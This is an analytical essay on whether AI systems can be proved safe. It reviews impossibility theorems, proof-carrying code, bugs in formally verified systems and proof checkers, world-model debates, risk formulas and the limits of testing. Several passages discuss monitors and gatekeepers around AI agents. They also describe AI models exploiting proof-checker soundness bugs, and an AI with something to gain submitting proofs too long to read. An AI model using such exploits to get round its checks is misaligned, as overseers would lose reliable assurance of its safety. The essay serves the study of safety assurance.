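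Particular cases of an undecidable problem can still be solved, as an example used by Alfonseca and colleagues has since shown. The "busy beaver" problem asks for the most that a simple machine with n internal states can do before it stops, and no algorithm solves it for every n. When they wrote, the case n = 5 was open because nobody had settled whether about 40 of the machines ever stop. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) solved this case with a computer-checked proof that determines whether each of 181,385,789 machines stops. The longest run that ends takes 47,176,870 steps. The example also gives the pessimists some support, since these machines are tiny and the longest-running six-state machine known to stop takes more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps.

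A single short program can also be too hard for anyone to prove safe or unsafe. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes one that goes through the even numbers from 4 upward and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved or refuted when the paper was written. But a gatekeeper who can't establish that the program is safe can refuse to run it and lose nothing of value.

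The argument therefore depends on assuming that a superintelligence can run any program. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues had already rejected such restrictions, arguing that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change must take in the state of the world and needs a programming language that can express any computation. Their point about language is weak, since the developers of the seL4 kernel wrote it in C, a general-purpose language, and still proved it correct.

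It may still be possible to prove whether an AI is safe even if it runs arbitrary programs. HaltHarm is unsafe because it harms people when given a program that stops at once. Sorting its inputs, to allow the harmless ones and block the rest, is undecidable, but an assessor who demands safety on every input can simply reject HaltHarm. And if an AI has no access to the harmful operation, it doesn't matter which programs it runs, which is why the proof about the retailer's payment gate holds for any agent.

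Some writers make it easier to conclude that containment is impossible by requiring a stronger form of control. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* defines complete control as fully predicting an AI's actions and ensuring that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. But a limit can be guaranteed without full prediction. The retailer can know that the day's refunds will stay within $20,000 without being able to predict any one of them. Haider infers that containment is impossible and recommends managing risk instead, but the theorems only show that one very strong form of control is unattainable.

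Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, makes a wider claim that does not depend on the halting problem. He argues that a proof deserves no more trust than whatever checked it, and that every checker must itself be checked, without end. More checking raises the probability that a proof is correct, but never to 100 percent. He concludes that AI is unverifiable because it is software and because it learns new behaviour. He also proposes that capability trades off against control, so a more generally intelligent system is less likely to be predictable or verifiable.

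The regress applies equally to Pythagoras' theorem, so it gives no special reason to doubt proofs about AI. It limits confidence in a proof, but that confidence can still be very high when the checker is a few hundred lines long and several people have written it independently. The trade-off between capability and control would be specific to AI, but Yampolskiy suggests it by analogy with physics and logic and does not derive it.

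### Designing systems for proof

An impossibility theorem about all programs covers even those written to defeat the checker, but engineers can choose which programs they build. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose to use this freedom by having computers run only "proof-carrying code", which comes with a formal proof that it meets its specification. The checker then only has to verify the proof, rather than work out what an unfamiliar program will do, and a program without a valid proof does not run.

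Finding the proof can still be very hard, because the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length. Splitting the proof into independent parts makes the search smaller. If a proof is 40 binary symbols long, there are about a trillion candidates, but only about two million if it splits into two independent halves of 20 symbols. Real proofs are far longer, but programmers already divide large programs into small parts that they can reason about separately.

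Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems people deploy under their proposal will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify. Instead, a network would learn how to do a task, and an AI would then turn that knowledge into ordinary code with a proof. They argue that little would be lost, because the strength of networks lies in learning and other kinds of program can run just as efficiently. Nobody has shown that what a large language model does can be rewritten as such code. They concede that an AI may need roughly human-level general intelligence to put its own knowledge into code, which some researchers would consider too late. Their reply defeats the argument from the halting problem, but it doesn't show that the systems companies now build can have such proofs.

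They also argue in the other direction, that a system must have a flaw if no proof of its safety exists, because computers have finitely many states. This is correct for a finite machine, since a search through all its states either finds a violation or amounts to a proof. But a proof that exists may be far too long for anyone to write down.

### Finite machines and infeasible checks

Turing's theorem assumes unlimited time and memory, which real machines don't have. A program with m bits of memory, counting everything that can change, has at most 2ᵐ states. If it runs by fixed rules without outside input, it must repeat a state within 2ᵐ steps and then loop, so if it has done no harm by then, it never will. In principle, this makes every question about its behaviour decidable. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, accepts that deployed language models, which read a limited amount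 of text and calculate with limited precision, do not strictly fall under Rice's theorem.

In practice the search is infeasible for all but the smallest machines, since 300 bits of memory allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Pérez-Acle proves that checking a program by reading its code can't always be faster than running it. Suppose the rule is that a program must not open the safe within T steps. An adversary writes a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, opens the safe if the verdict is "permitted", and does nothing if the verdict is "forbidden". If the checker finishes early enough for the program to open the safe within T steps, its verdict is wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore take about T steps on this program, so in the worst case it is no faster than running the program in a sandbox. Pérez-Acle tested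 eight checkers against programs of this kind, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The one that simulated the program for the whole period was right every time, and the seven faster ones were wrong every time.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies similarly to Melo and colleagues' proposal to restrict advanced AI to finite machines that are guaranteed to stop. He accepts that safety is then decidable for any one fixed system, but the problem is PSPACE-hard in the worst case, as is working out perfect play on ever larger chessboards. A guarantee that covers all possible finite configurations at once is again undecidable.

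Haider then considers an AI that rewrites itself, and proves that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the next rewrite will preserve its safety status. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate. He assumes, however, that the rewriting process turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. If the process accepts a new version only with a correct proof that it meets the original specification, that assumption is false and the theorem does not apply. The proof checker would have to remain outside the part that the AI can rewrite. Löb's theorem, which Haider cites, implies that a consistent formal system cannot in general prove its own soundness.

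These are all worst cases, and a designer can often stay away from them, as the designer of the retailer's gate did.

### Three theorems from 2026

Agarwal presents the limits as a trilemma in which no checker can be sound, complete and tractable if safety means correct behaviour on every possible input. A sound checker never certifies an unsafe system, a complete checker certifies every safe one, and a tractable checker's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size. For ordinary neural networks, the trilemma depends on the unproved but widely believed assumption that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems cannot be solved quickly even though their answers can be checked quickly. For idealised systems that can carry out any computation, Rice's theorem rules out a sound and complete checker however long it runs.

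She adds a second argument, based on the limited information a checker can get from tests. A tractable checker can test only finitely many inputs, and she assumes that for any finite set of inputs, some safe system and some unsafe system behave identically on all of them. In her example, each system takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if it is above a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. A system counts as safe if θ is at most 0.05. Tests at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 give the same results for a safe system with θ = 0.04 and an unsafe one with θ = 0.06, so a sound checker that relies on these tests must reject both. This argument applies only to checkers that have access to nothing but outputs, since a checker that can read θ can distinguish the two systems. The trilemma holds without this argument, because the computational argument is enough to rule out having all three properties together.

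*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) uses Kolmogorov complexity to prove a limit on verification. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it, so a million zeros have low complexity and a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity. In the theorem, the string x records what the AI received in one interaction, what it did, and the policy that applied. The theorem applies to a proof system that can express statements about policies and complexity, never proves anything false, and has proofs that a program can list. For large enough n, such a system cannot prove "x complies with the policy and has complexity above n" for any x.

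Suppose the system proved, for n = 1,000,000, that some string x can be printed only by a program of more than n bits. A program could list the system's proofs until it found one of this form, and then print the string it mentions. If the description of the proof system and the search took 10,000 bits, the program would need only about 20 more to write down n. A program of about 10,020 bits would then print a string that the system had proved needs more than a million.

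Hasan's theorem does not support the conclusion that no fixed proof system can certify every compliant interaction above a given complexity. The theorem is about proving that an interaction is both compliant and highly complex, and high complexity is already impossible to prove by itself. Suppose the policy is that a refund must not exceed $500, and a customer sends a million random characters. The record is extremely complex, but a $20 refund complies, and comparing the two amounts proves it. Such records can be common enough to meet Hasan's further assumption that, for infinitely many lengths, compliant strings make up at least some fixed fraction of all strings of that length. The theorem does not rule out Hasan's recommendation to attach a proof to each individual output.

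Pérez-Acle's main theorem concerns a gatekeeper with two rulebooks, one for programs to allow and one for programs to refuse. Every entry must rest on finite evidence that a machine can check. The theorem assumes that programs can express any computation, with no limit on time or memory, and it covers three rules:

| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
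|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Never let the published output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

None of these rules allows both rulebooks to be complete without error. If a rule forbids an action and an n-bit program checks a rulebook's evidence, the rulebook misses a safe program of about n bits. That program searches for evidence of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds any. A sound rulebook can't contain such evidence, so the program searches forever and is safe. Anyone who trusts the rulebook can work out that the program is safe and add it to a larger rulebook, which then misses another program.

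### The price of rejecting safe systems

All three theorems allow a sound checker that rejects some safe systems. How many it rejects depends on the checker and the property. Agarwal trained a small network with two inputs and 32 internal units to keep its output at or above 0.5 over a square region, then applied interval bound propagation to increasingly large parts of that region. The method certified a part covering 49 percent of the square but returned "inconclusive" for larger parts. The network was right on only 95 percent of a grid of test points, so some of the uncertified area may have contained real violations, and the 49 percent figure does not show how much safe area the method failed to certify.

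Pérez-Acle used toy programs to measure how often sound checks succeed. The crudest, which admits only models that contain no forbidden action, accepted 71.9 percent of the safe models with three states and 47.3 percent of those with five. For secrecy, the corresponding share fell from 35.3 to 10.9 percent. Better methods certified 98.2 percent of 483,641 programs of up to four instructions as safe or unsafe, without an error. For secrecy, they certified 42.6 percent of the programs whose true status he could determine. His simulations of 2.2 million random programs suggest that ordinary programs rarely cause the difficulties in his theorems, whereas programs written to defeat a checker always can.

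Rejecting a safe program is tolerable if its author can rewrite it. The Linux operating system does this with eBPF, which runs small extension programs inside its core. A verifier admits only the programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some harmless ones. Rejecting a safe large trained network is a much bigger problem, because nobody can simply rewrite the network in a form that is easier to prove safe.

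### *The Alignment Trap*

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) reaches the most sweeping conclusion. He argues that no AI can ever qualify as a safety-critical system in the engineering sense. He offers five mathematical arguments against safe AI, but this conclusion follows from two premises that are not mathematical: that safety-critical engineering relies on listing every way a system can fail, and that AI is, by definition, what people use where such a list is impossible.

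The conclusion depends on the premise about engineering, which is false. At Sizewell B, the engineers relied on a target failure rate for the primary protection system and on a simple, separate backup, not on a list of every fault. A proof doesn't need a list either, since the proof of the refund cap covers every sequence of requests without listing them. The definition of AI is also too narrow. It would exclude the collision-avoidance networks in the verification competitions, and tools can check the properties of those networks.

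The mathematical arguments do not show that proof is impossible in principle. Yao proves that checking safety is coNP-complete: a bad input can be checked quickly and shows that a system is unsafe, but no known kind of short proof establishes safety in every case. This assumes worst-case guarantees and systems flexible enough to compute any yes-or-no function on a given set of inputs. It is again a result about the whole class of such systems, and particular ones may have short proofs. Yao also argues that a search would almost never find a safe behaviour, because safe behaviours have "measure zero" among all possible behaviours. But a deliberate search can find members of a measure-zero set, such as the whole numbers among the points on a line.

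### What remains provable

Restricting the system is one way around the theorems. A verifier can accept only programs without open-ended loops, or a platform can cap running time, as the Ethereum blockchain does by charging for each step of computation. For a learned network, an assessor can prove a property over a bounded region of inputs. Agarwal warns that showing that this region covers the inputs that arrive in real use may be harder than the proof itself.

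Another way is to choose a property that evidence can confirm. Pérez-Acle proves that evidence can confirm compliance with a rule about visible behaviour exactly when a finite record is enough to establish it and nothing the program does later can undo it. The rule "never pays a fraudster" doesn't qualify, because the program could still pay one later, but "checks the customer's identity before its first payment" does, because no later action can change the fact that the check came first. The second rule is weaker, but people can verify it without knowing what the program will do later.

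The third way is to prove something about a part of the system that encloses the AI, without proving anything about the AI itself. A monitor that intercepts each forbidden action works without predicting whether the AI will attempt one. The retailer's gate, for example, works without predicting whether the agent will stop or what it will request tomorrow. But a monitor can enforce only rules about what it can observe.

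## How a correct proof can leave a system unsafe

The proof of the refund cap is correct, but the retailer can still lose far more than $20,000 in a day. Suppose the company also lets its agent send gift cards to placate customers who are not owed any money. The cards come from the marketing department's system, so they never pass through the payment gate. A fraudster finds a message that earns a $100 card every time and sends it 600 times in one day. That day, the agent pays $4,000 in refunds and gives away $60,000 in gift cards. The theorem is still true because it concerns only the gate's running total, which is $4,000.

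The theorem's assumptions also held, since no refund left the company by another route. The manager wrongly inferred that losses would stay within the cap because refunds would. The company could add gift cards to the running total, but the same problem would return once someone let the agent issue store credit.

A valid-looking proof and a mishap can go together for four reasons:

1. The specification is wrong. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice. If a request for $80 arrives twice, the gate pays the customer twice, and both payments comply with a rule about the daily total.
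2. The world model omits a route to harm, such as the gift cards.
3. An assumption about hardware or people is false. The proof assumes that the total returns to zero only at midnight, but a clerk might reset it by hand after a power cut.
4. The checker has an error and accepts a proof that is not valid.

Hardware faults can break the cap even if nobody changes the program. In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro describes "Row Hammer" attacks, in which certain patterns of memory access flip bits in ordinary memory chips. If the gate stores a total of $19,800 as a binary number and the bit worth 16,384 flips, the total becomes $3,416, and the gate will approve another $16,584. Omohundro proposes proving that the code never uses the dangerous patterns. This replaces an assumption about the chip with a narrower one about which patterns are dangerous.

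A proof checker cannot detect a wrong specification or a missing route, so *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) assigns those checks to people and has the verifier check the proof.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports a search for bugs in three programs that came with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each program keeps copies of the same data on several computers, and the copies must stay consistent even when machines crash. The protocols for this are hard to get right. The team spent more than eight months looking for bugs, including protocol errors, by reading the code and testing it under simulated network and disk faults. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols.

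| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | The rules did not require each command to take effect exactly once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could report an incorrect program as verified |
| Shim layer, the code that connects the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A server deleted its old backup before it had saved the new one |

Nine of the 11 shim bugs could make servers crash or hang. One crash happened in code that Verdi's tools had generated from the verified part. The proof did not cover memory use, and a function that listed missing entries ran out of memory when one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind.

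The specification bug in IronFleet is the same kind of error as the retailer's duplicate refund. IronFleet discarded duplicate requests, but its specification did not require it to. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch this feature off, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that their definition of correctness did not include exactly-once execution. The altered program was correct by that definition, but an application that relied on each order taking effect only once could have carried one out twice.

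The team studied only three research prototypes and concentrated on source code and specifications, so they may have missed faults in the operating system or hardware. The results still suggest that proof helped where developers applied it. Unverified systems of this kind have many protocol errors, and IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim bugs.

A case from 2026 followed the same pattern, although AI agents wrote both the program and its proofs. Ten agents built lean-zip, a version of a widely used compression library, and proved that decompressing a compressed file of up to a gigabyte always returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on lean-zip by another AI agent, which was not given the proofs or the documentation that would have revealed that the code was verified. In about 105.8 million test runs,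 the agent found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find a crash in the part that reads archive files, which nobody had proved anything about, and a memory error in the runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program depends on. The Lean developers fixed the runtime error in April, according to Lean's release notes (2026).

### When the checker is wrong

In July 2026 the Lean developers repaired the kernel of their proof checker twice. Patrick Hulin found the first bug with the help of an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program running alongside the kernel could use this bug to get any theorem accepted. According to Lean's notes, however, such a program already had cruder ways to do this, and the bug did not affect the recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs.

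The second bug did affect that procedure. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) reports that the kernel accepted it and listed no extra assumptions. So did Nanoda, an independently written checker. According to Lean's notes, Kumar's proof exploited a different bug in each checker.

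Independent checkers protect well against honest mistakes, since an error in a proof is unlikely to trigger a flaw in both checkers. They protect less well against someone who searches for a proof that defeats both, because that person can keep searching until they find one. AI makes such searches easier. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, expects more of these cases. Brossard quotes him as writing, "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels." De Moura submitted a fix on the day Kiran Gopinathan reported the bug, and anyone can recheck an old proof on the repaired kernel.

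A false proof can also pass when the kernel works correctly. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a proof a few lines long of a theorem that took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. The short proof exploits a function that returns one result according to Lean's logic and another when it runs as compiled code. It relies on the additional assumption that the compiled code is right, which Lean lists on request. A reader who checked only that Lean had accepted the proof would have missed the assumption.

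This hardly matters for the retailer's gate, because a person can read the whole proof in a minute. It matters more when an AI with something to gain submits a proof too long for anyone to read.

### The dispute over world models

The retailer could have found the gift cards by listing what the agent was able to do. For AI systems that act in the physical world or influence people, critics doubt that anyone can complete such a list. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that a proof derives conclusions from a complete set of rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no such set for the situations that matter. Ammann's *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI* treats his critique as one of the two most substantive. Engineers formally verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They proved that the software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they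 did not prove that the rover would land. By one analysis, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure on Mars missions.

Biology is much harder to model. Dickson argues that predicting exactly what a new virus would do to someone would require simulating the virus and the body over years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one unusually simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A model also needs data about the initial state of the world, and mapping about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes. Human behaviour is also hard to model, because whether a chatbot's answer misinforms anyone depends on who repeats it and where. Even a genuine photograph can mislead when someone presents it out of context. Dickson also points out that a proof about a machine's design doesn't show that the actual machine matches the design.

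Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the widely used software-testing library Hypothesis, reaches a similar conclusion in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. The talk distinguishes the properties people care about, the specification, the implementation and reality, each of which can fail to match the next. In the retailer's case, the proof showed that the gate's code met the specification, but the loss happened because the specification didn't match what the owners cared about. Hatfield-Dodds grants that a verifier could prove an AI safe relative to a world model, but objects that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone must still show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather put the effort into asking directly what could go wrong and why.

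Moving a problem can still be useful if it becomes easier to solve, which depends on the domain. The defenders differ in how much of the world they try to cover in their replies.

**Conservative models.** Ammann replies, as Dalrymple and colleagues do, that a world model need not be exact if it errs on the side of caution. For a virus, Ammann suggests modelling only whether any of its proteins could get it into a human cell, and rejecting every virus that might. This would also reject some useful gene therapies, but nobody would have to simulate a human body. The suggestion answers Dickson's point about precision better than the one about completeness, because it would miss another route Dickson mentioned, in which someone uses a gene-editing tool to insert a DNA sequence that might do harm into a cell. A conservative model is cautious only about the routes it includes, and nobody had included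 the route involving the gift cards.

Dickson thought the advocates were promising a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martinez Suñe replied that the specification can include a probability of harm, as Dalrymple and colleagues allow. Britain's Safeguarded AI programme also relaxed its requirements early on. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) broadens one part of the programme beyond sound bounds to include estimates guaranteed to be correct only in the limit, provided they incorporate adversarial training. Such an estimate may still be too low after any finite amount of computing.

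A guarantee can also cover only a short time. In one design that Ammann describes, the verifier checks only about two steps ahead that a simpler backup could still return the system to safety. As in the self-driving car, a monitor checks for errors in the model. When a guarantee depends on stated assumptions, those assumptions identify what to monitor. Hatfield-Dodds therefore overstated the case in a comment on Ammann's essay, which objected that monitoring would be pointless if one really had a guarantee. But the monitor must be able to detect when an assumption fails, and a payment monitor that tracked only refunds would have detected nothing unusual on the Saturday of the gift cards.

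Omohundro, replying to Hatfield-Dodds, agrees that proofs about the inside of a large language model are unlikely to be practical. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, written by someone who works on formal methods, calls that whole approach a nonstarter. Omohundro would instead put a gatekeeper between the AI and its actions. Hatfield-Dodds had said that proving DNA safe for humans would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro answered that a DNA synthesizer needs only a list of sequences approved by a biosafety board and a proof that the machine makes nothing else. That proof covers only the software and hardware. The board makes the biological judgement, and if it approves a dangerous sequence by mistake, the verified machine will still allow it.

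Ammann and Hatfield-Dodds disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. Ammann recommends the method for power grids, supply chains and the security of critical software, but doesn't consider it promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open. Hatfield-Dodds also favours using AI to write verified software, but denies that this can replace work on the safety of AI itself. They still disagree about whether the domains that people can model well include the ones where AI is most dangerous. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains when they argue that the method is feasible, but to the dangers of general AI when they argue that it is needed.

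### How much a small doubt costs

An estimate of risk should account for how likely the argument for safety is to be wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives a short formula for this. Suppose an assessor has an argument that a system's probability of failure on demand is at most qL, and is at least pL confident that this claim is true. If the claim is false, the assessor is sure that the probability of failure is no higher than some larger figure, qH.

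Let c be the probability that the claim is true. The chance of failure on the next demand is an average over the two cases, so

P(failure) ≤ c × qL + (1 − c) × qH.

Because qL is smaller than qH, the right-hand side shrinks as c grows. The assessor knows only that c is at least pL, so the worst case is c = pL:

P(failure) ≤ pL × qL + (1 − pL) × qH.

Bishop and colleagues consider a system claimed to fail at most once in a billion demands. They assume 99 percent confidence in that claim and, if it is wrong, a failure rate of at most one in 1,000. The overall chance of failure per demand could then be as high as 0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³, or about one in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the claimed limit, and almost all of it comes from the 1 percent doubt. The other rows below each change one of these numbers.

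| Claimed limit (qL) | Confidence (pL) | Worst case if the claim is wrong (qH) | Bound on the chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 99% | 10⁻³ | 1.0001 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻¹² | 99% | 10⁻³ | 1.0000 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0 | 99% | 10⁻³ | 1.0000 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 99.9% | 10⁻³ | 1.0010 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 99% | 10⁻⁴ | 1.0010 × 10⁻⁶ |

Cutting the doubt from 1 percent to 0.1 percent improves the bound tenfold, while lowering the claimed limit a thousandfold, or even proving that failure is impossible, improves it by only about one part in 10,000. A proof can therefore be very valuable, but mainly because it rules out mistakes and so raises pL. The proofs of the three distributed systems apparently did this for protocol errors.

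The numbers are illustrative, and the worst case is the hardest to justify. The earlier example from Bloomfield and colleagues uses the same formula with qH = 1. For an aircraft, engineers have some basis for a lower qH, because safety claims that prove wrong are usually not wildly wrong. Bishop and colleagues want companies and regulators to record how often past claims were wrong and by how much. A general-purpose AI has no comparable history. Failure-free operation would gradually lower the bound, but during early use most of it would come from doubt about the safety claim.

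### Backup claims and the Boeing 737 MAX

A backup claim is a weaker claim that may still be true if the main one is false. Suppose the assessor also has a separate argument that the system fails on at most one demand in a million, and would be 90 percent confident of this even after learning that the one-in-a-billion claim was wrong. The worst case of one in 1,000 then applies only if both claims are false, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. The bound becomes

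0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × (0.9 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.1 × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶.

This is ten times better than the original bound, even though the backup claim is a thousand times weaker than the main claim and less certain. The backup claim helps because it reduces the risk in the cases that account for nearly all of it. But the 90 percent must hold in those cases. A second payment gate that also counted only refunds would be useless on the day of the gift cards. A card supplier that honoured no more than $10,000 of cards a day would limit the loss.

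Bishop and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of how badly wrong a safety assessment can be. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the plane in March 2017. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS had pushed the nose down when it should not have.

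Boeing had considered this failure. In its hazard assessment, it relied on the pilots as the backup, assuming they would recognise the fault as runaway trim, a familiar problem with the controls on the tail, and correct it at once. After the crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect the crew. According to Flying magazine, the warnings on the accident flights overwhelmed the pilots and kept them from diagnosing the problem immediately. The pilots might have handled the fault in a quiet cockpit, but the failure they were meant to correct also set off the warnings.

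Boeing had based its assumption about pilots on FAA guidance, which the NTSB found allowed such assumptions without clear direction on how to account for multiple alerts. An inspector who checked only that Boeing had followed the guidance would have found nothing wrong. A formal proof that used the same assumption would have reached the same false conclusion that the aircraft was safe, although certification is not a mathematical proof. The congressional investigation also blamed production pressure and a culture of concealment.

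### Arguments about very unlikely catastrophes

Pilots and passengers can at least learn from earlier flights. For a catastrophe that could happen only once, the argument may be the only evidence. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, treat this case with nearly the same formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

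A report that puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion has estimated only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe (X) if the report's argument is sound (A). If there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument is flawed, and in that case one chance in 1,000 of catastrophe, the total risk is just over one in a million. A report that declares the catastrophe impossible sets P(X | A) to zero but leaves the risk from a flawed argument unchanged.

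Ord and colleagues need a realistic figure for P(not A) because they want a best estimate for a single event, whereas Bishop and colleagues calculate an upper limit for a system in repeated use. Ord and colleagues start with the rate at which scientific papers are retracted. In a large medical database it was about 6 in 100,000, but one statistical model estimated that it would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Retraction rates are only a rough guide to P(not A), because many flawed papers are never retracted and fields differ.

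"Probing the Improbable" sorts flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 involved an error of model. Its designers understood the physics and knew the stakes were high. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because they had left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy.

A safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, shows that a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. One analysis put the chance that the collider would turn the Earth into "strange matter" below two in a billion per year of operation. The analysis took about 30 steps, and even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3 percent chance of a flaw. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in how the analysis used the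 Earth's survival as evidence of safety. That evidence is weak because nobody would be here to observe the Earth if it had been destroyed. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original.

Ord and colleagues respond to the objection that, by this reasoning, no action is ever safe enough, since any argument might be wrong. They reply that when an action has no plausible way of causing disaster, as with dropping a pencil, not acting is just as likely to cause one, so the two doubts cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there were a 90 percent chance that they were mistaken and the one-in-a-billion figure should be taken at face value, the estimate would still rise to about one in 10 million.

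Further arguments can reduce the doubt if they don't share the same weaknesses. Physicists gave three reasons not to fear black holes from the Large Hadron Collider. Several theories imply that any black hole it made would evaporate at once. If one did not evaporate, it would probably keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would long ago have produced similar black holes that matter would have stopped. If it were stable and neutral, either it would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last, or black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

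## What failure-free tests can show

Nobody can yet prove that the retailer's agent grants only correct refunds, but the retailer can test it. Suppose staff pick 10,000 requests at random from the company's files, put them to the agent, check every decision and find no wrongful refunds. The failure rate they can claim depends on the number of tests and on assumptions about them, several of which AI systems tend to violate.

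### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that the agent grants a wrongful refund on one request. If the tests are independent and resemble real requests, the agent passes all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3 and the bound is

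p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 3 in 10,000, which meets the retailer's target of fewer than one wrongful refund in 1,000 requests. But if the business grows to 50,000 requests a month, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean about 15 wrongful refunds a month. So the tests give no assurance of a month without wrongful refunds, even though they support the claim that the rate is below the target.

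If the staff had found one wrongful refund in the 10,000 tests, the bound would rise from 3 to about 4.7 in 10,000, and they would need roughly 5,800 more tests without a failure to bring it back to 3.

Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has suffered, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The bound can be far higher than the true rate, because a small trial gives a high bound even for a harmless drug. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial with no recorded harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. The retailer should ask this too. If its staff recognise only half of all wrongful refunds, the test shows only that the recognisable ones occur at a rate below 3 in 10,000, and the full rate could be up to 6 in 10,000.

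### One failure in a billion hours

For the most dangerous systems, the required failure rates are much lower. In aviation, the best-known limit is that each kind of catastrophic failure may occur at most about once in a billion hours. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) explains that this limit comes from requiring catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none is expected in the whole life of an aircraft type. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10 million hours. If each of ten subsystems could fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are a hundred possible failures, so each must be about a hundred times rarer than once in 10 million hours.

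By the rule of three, demonstrating this rate takes 3 billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years for one unit or 340 years for a thousand units running in parallel. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system that fails on one ten-hour flight in a billion. They calculated that engineers testing ten copies would wait about 114,000 years on average to see one failure. Rushby considers this kind of testing feasible for measuring failure rates down to about one in 10,000.

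Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking how long a system will keep working. Suppose an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate sees a system run for t₀ hours without failing. In their analysis, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a thousand failure-free hours justify even odds on another thousand, and even odds on a billion require a billion failure-free hours. An observer can reach a stronger conclusion only by starting with a stronger belief. In one example, an observer who tests for 1,000 hours and wants even odds on a million must have roughly that confidence before testing begins.

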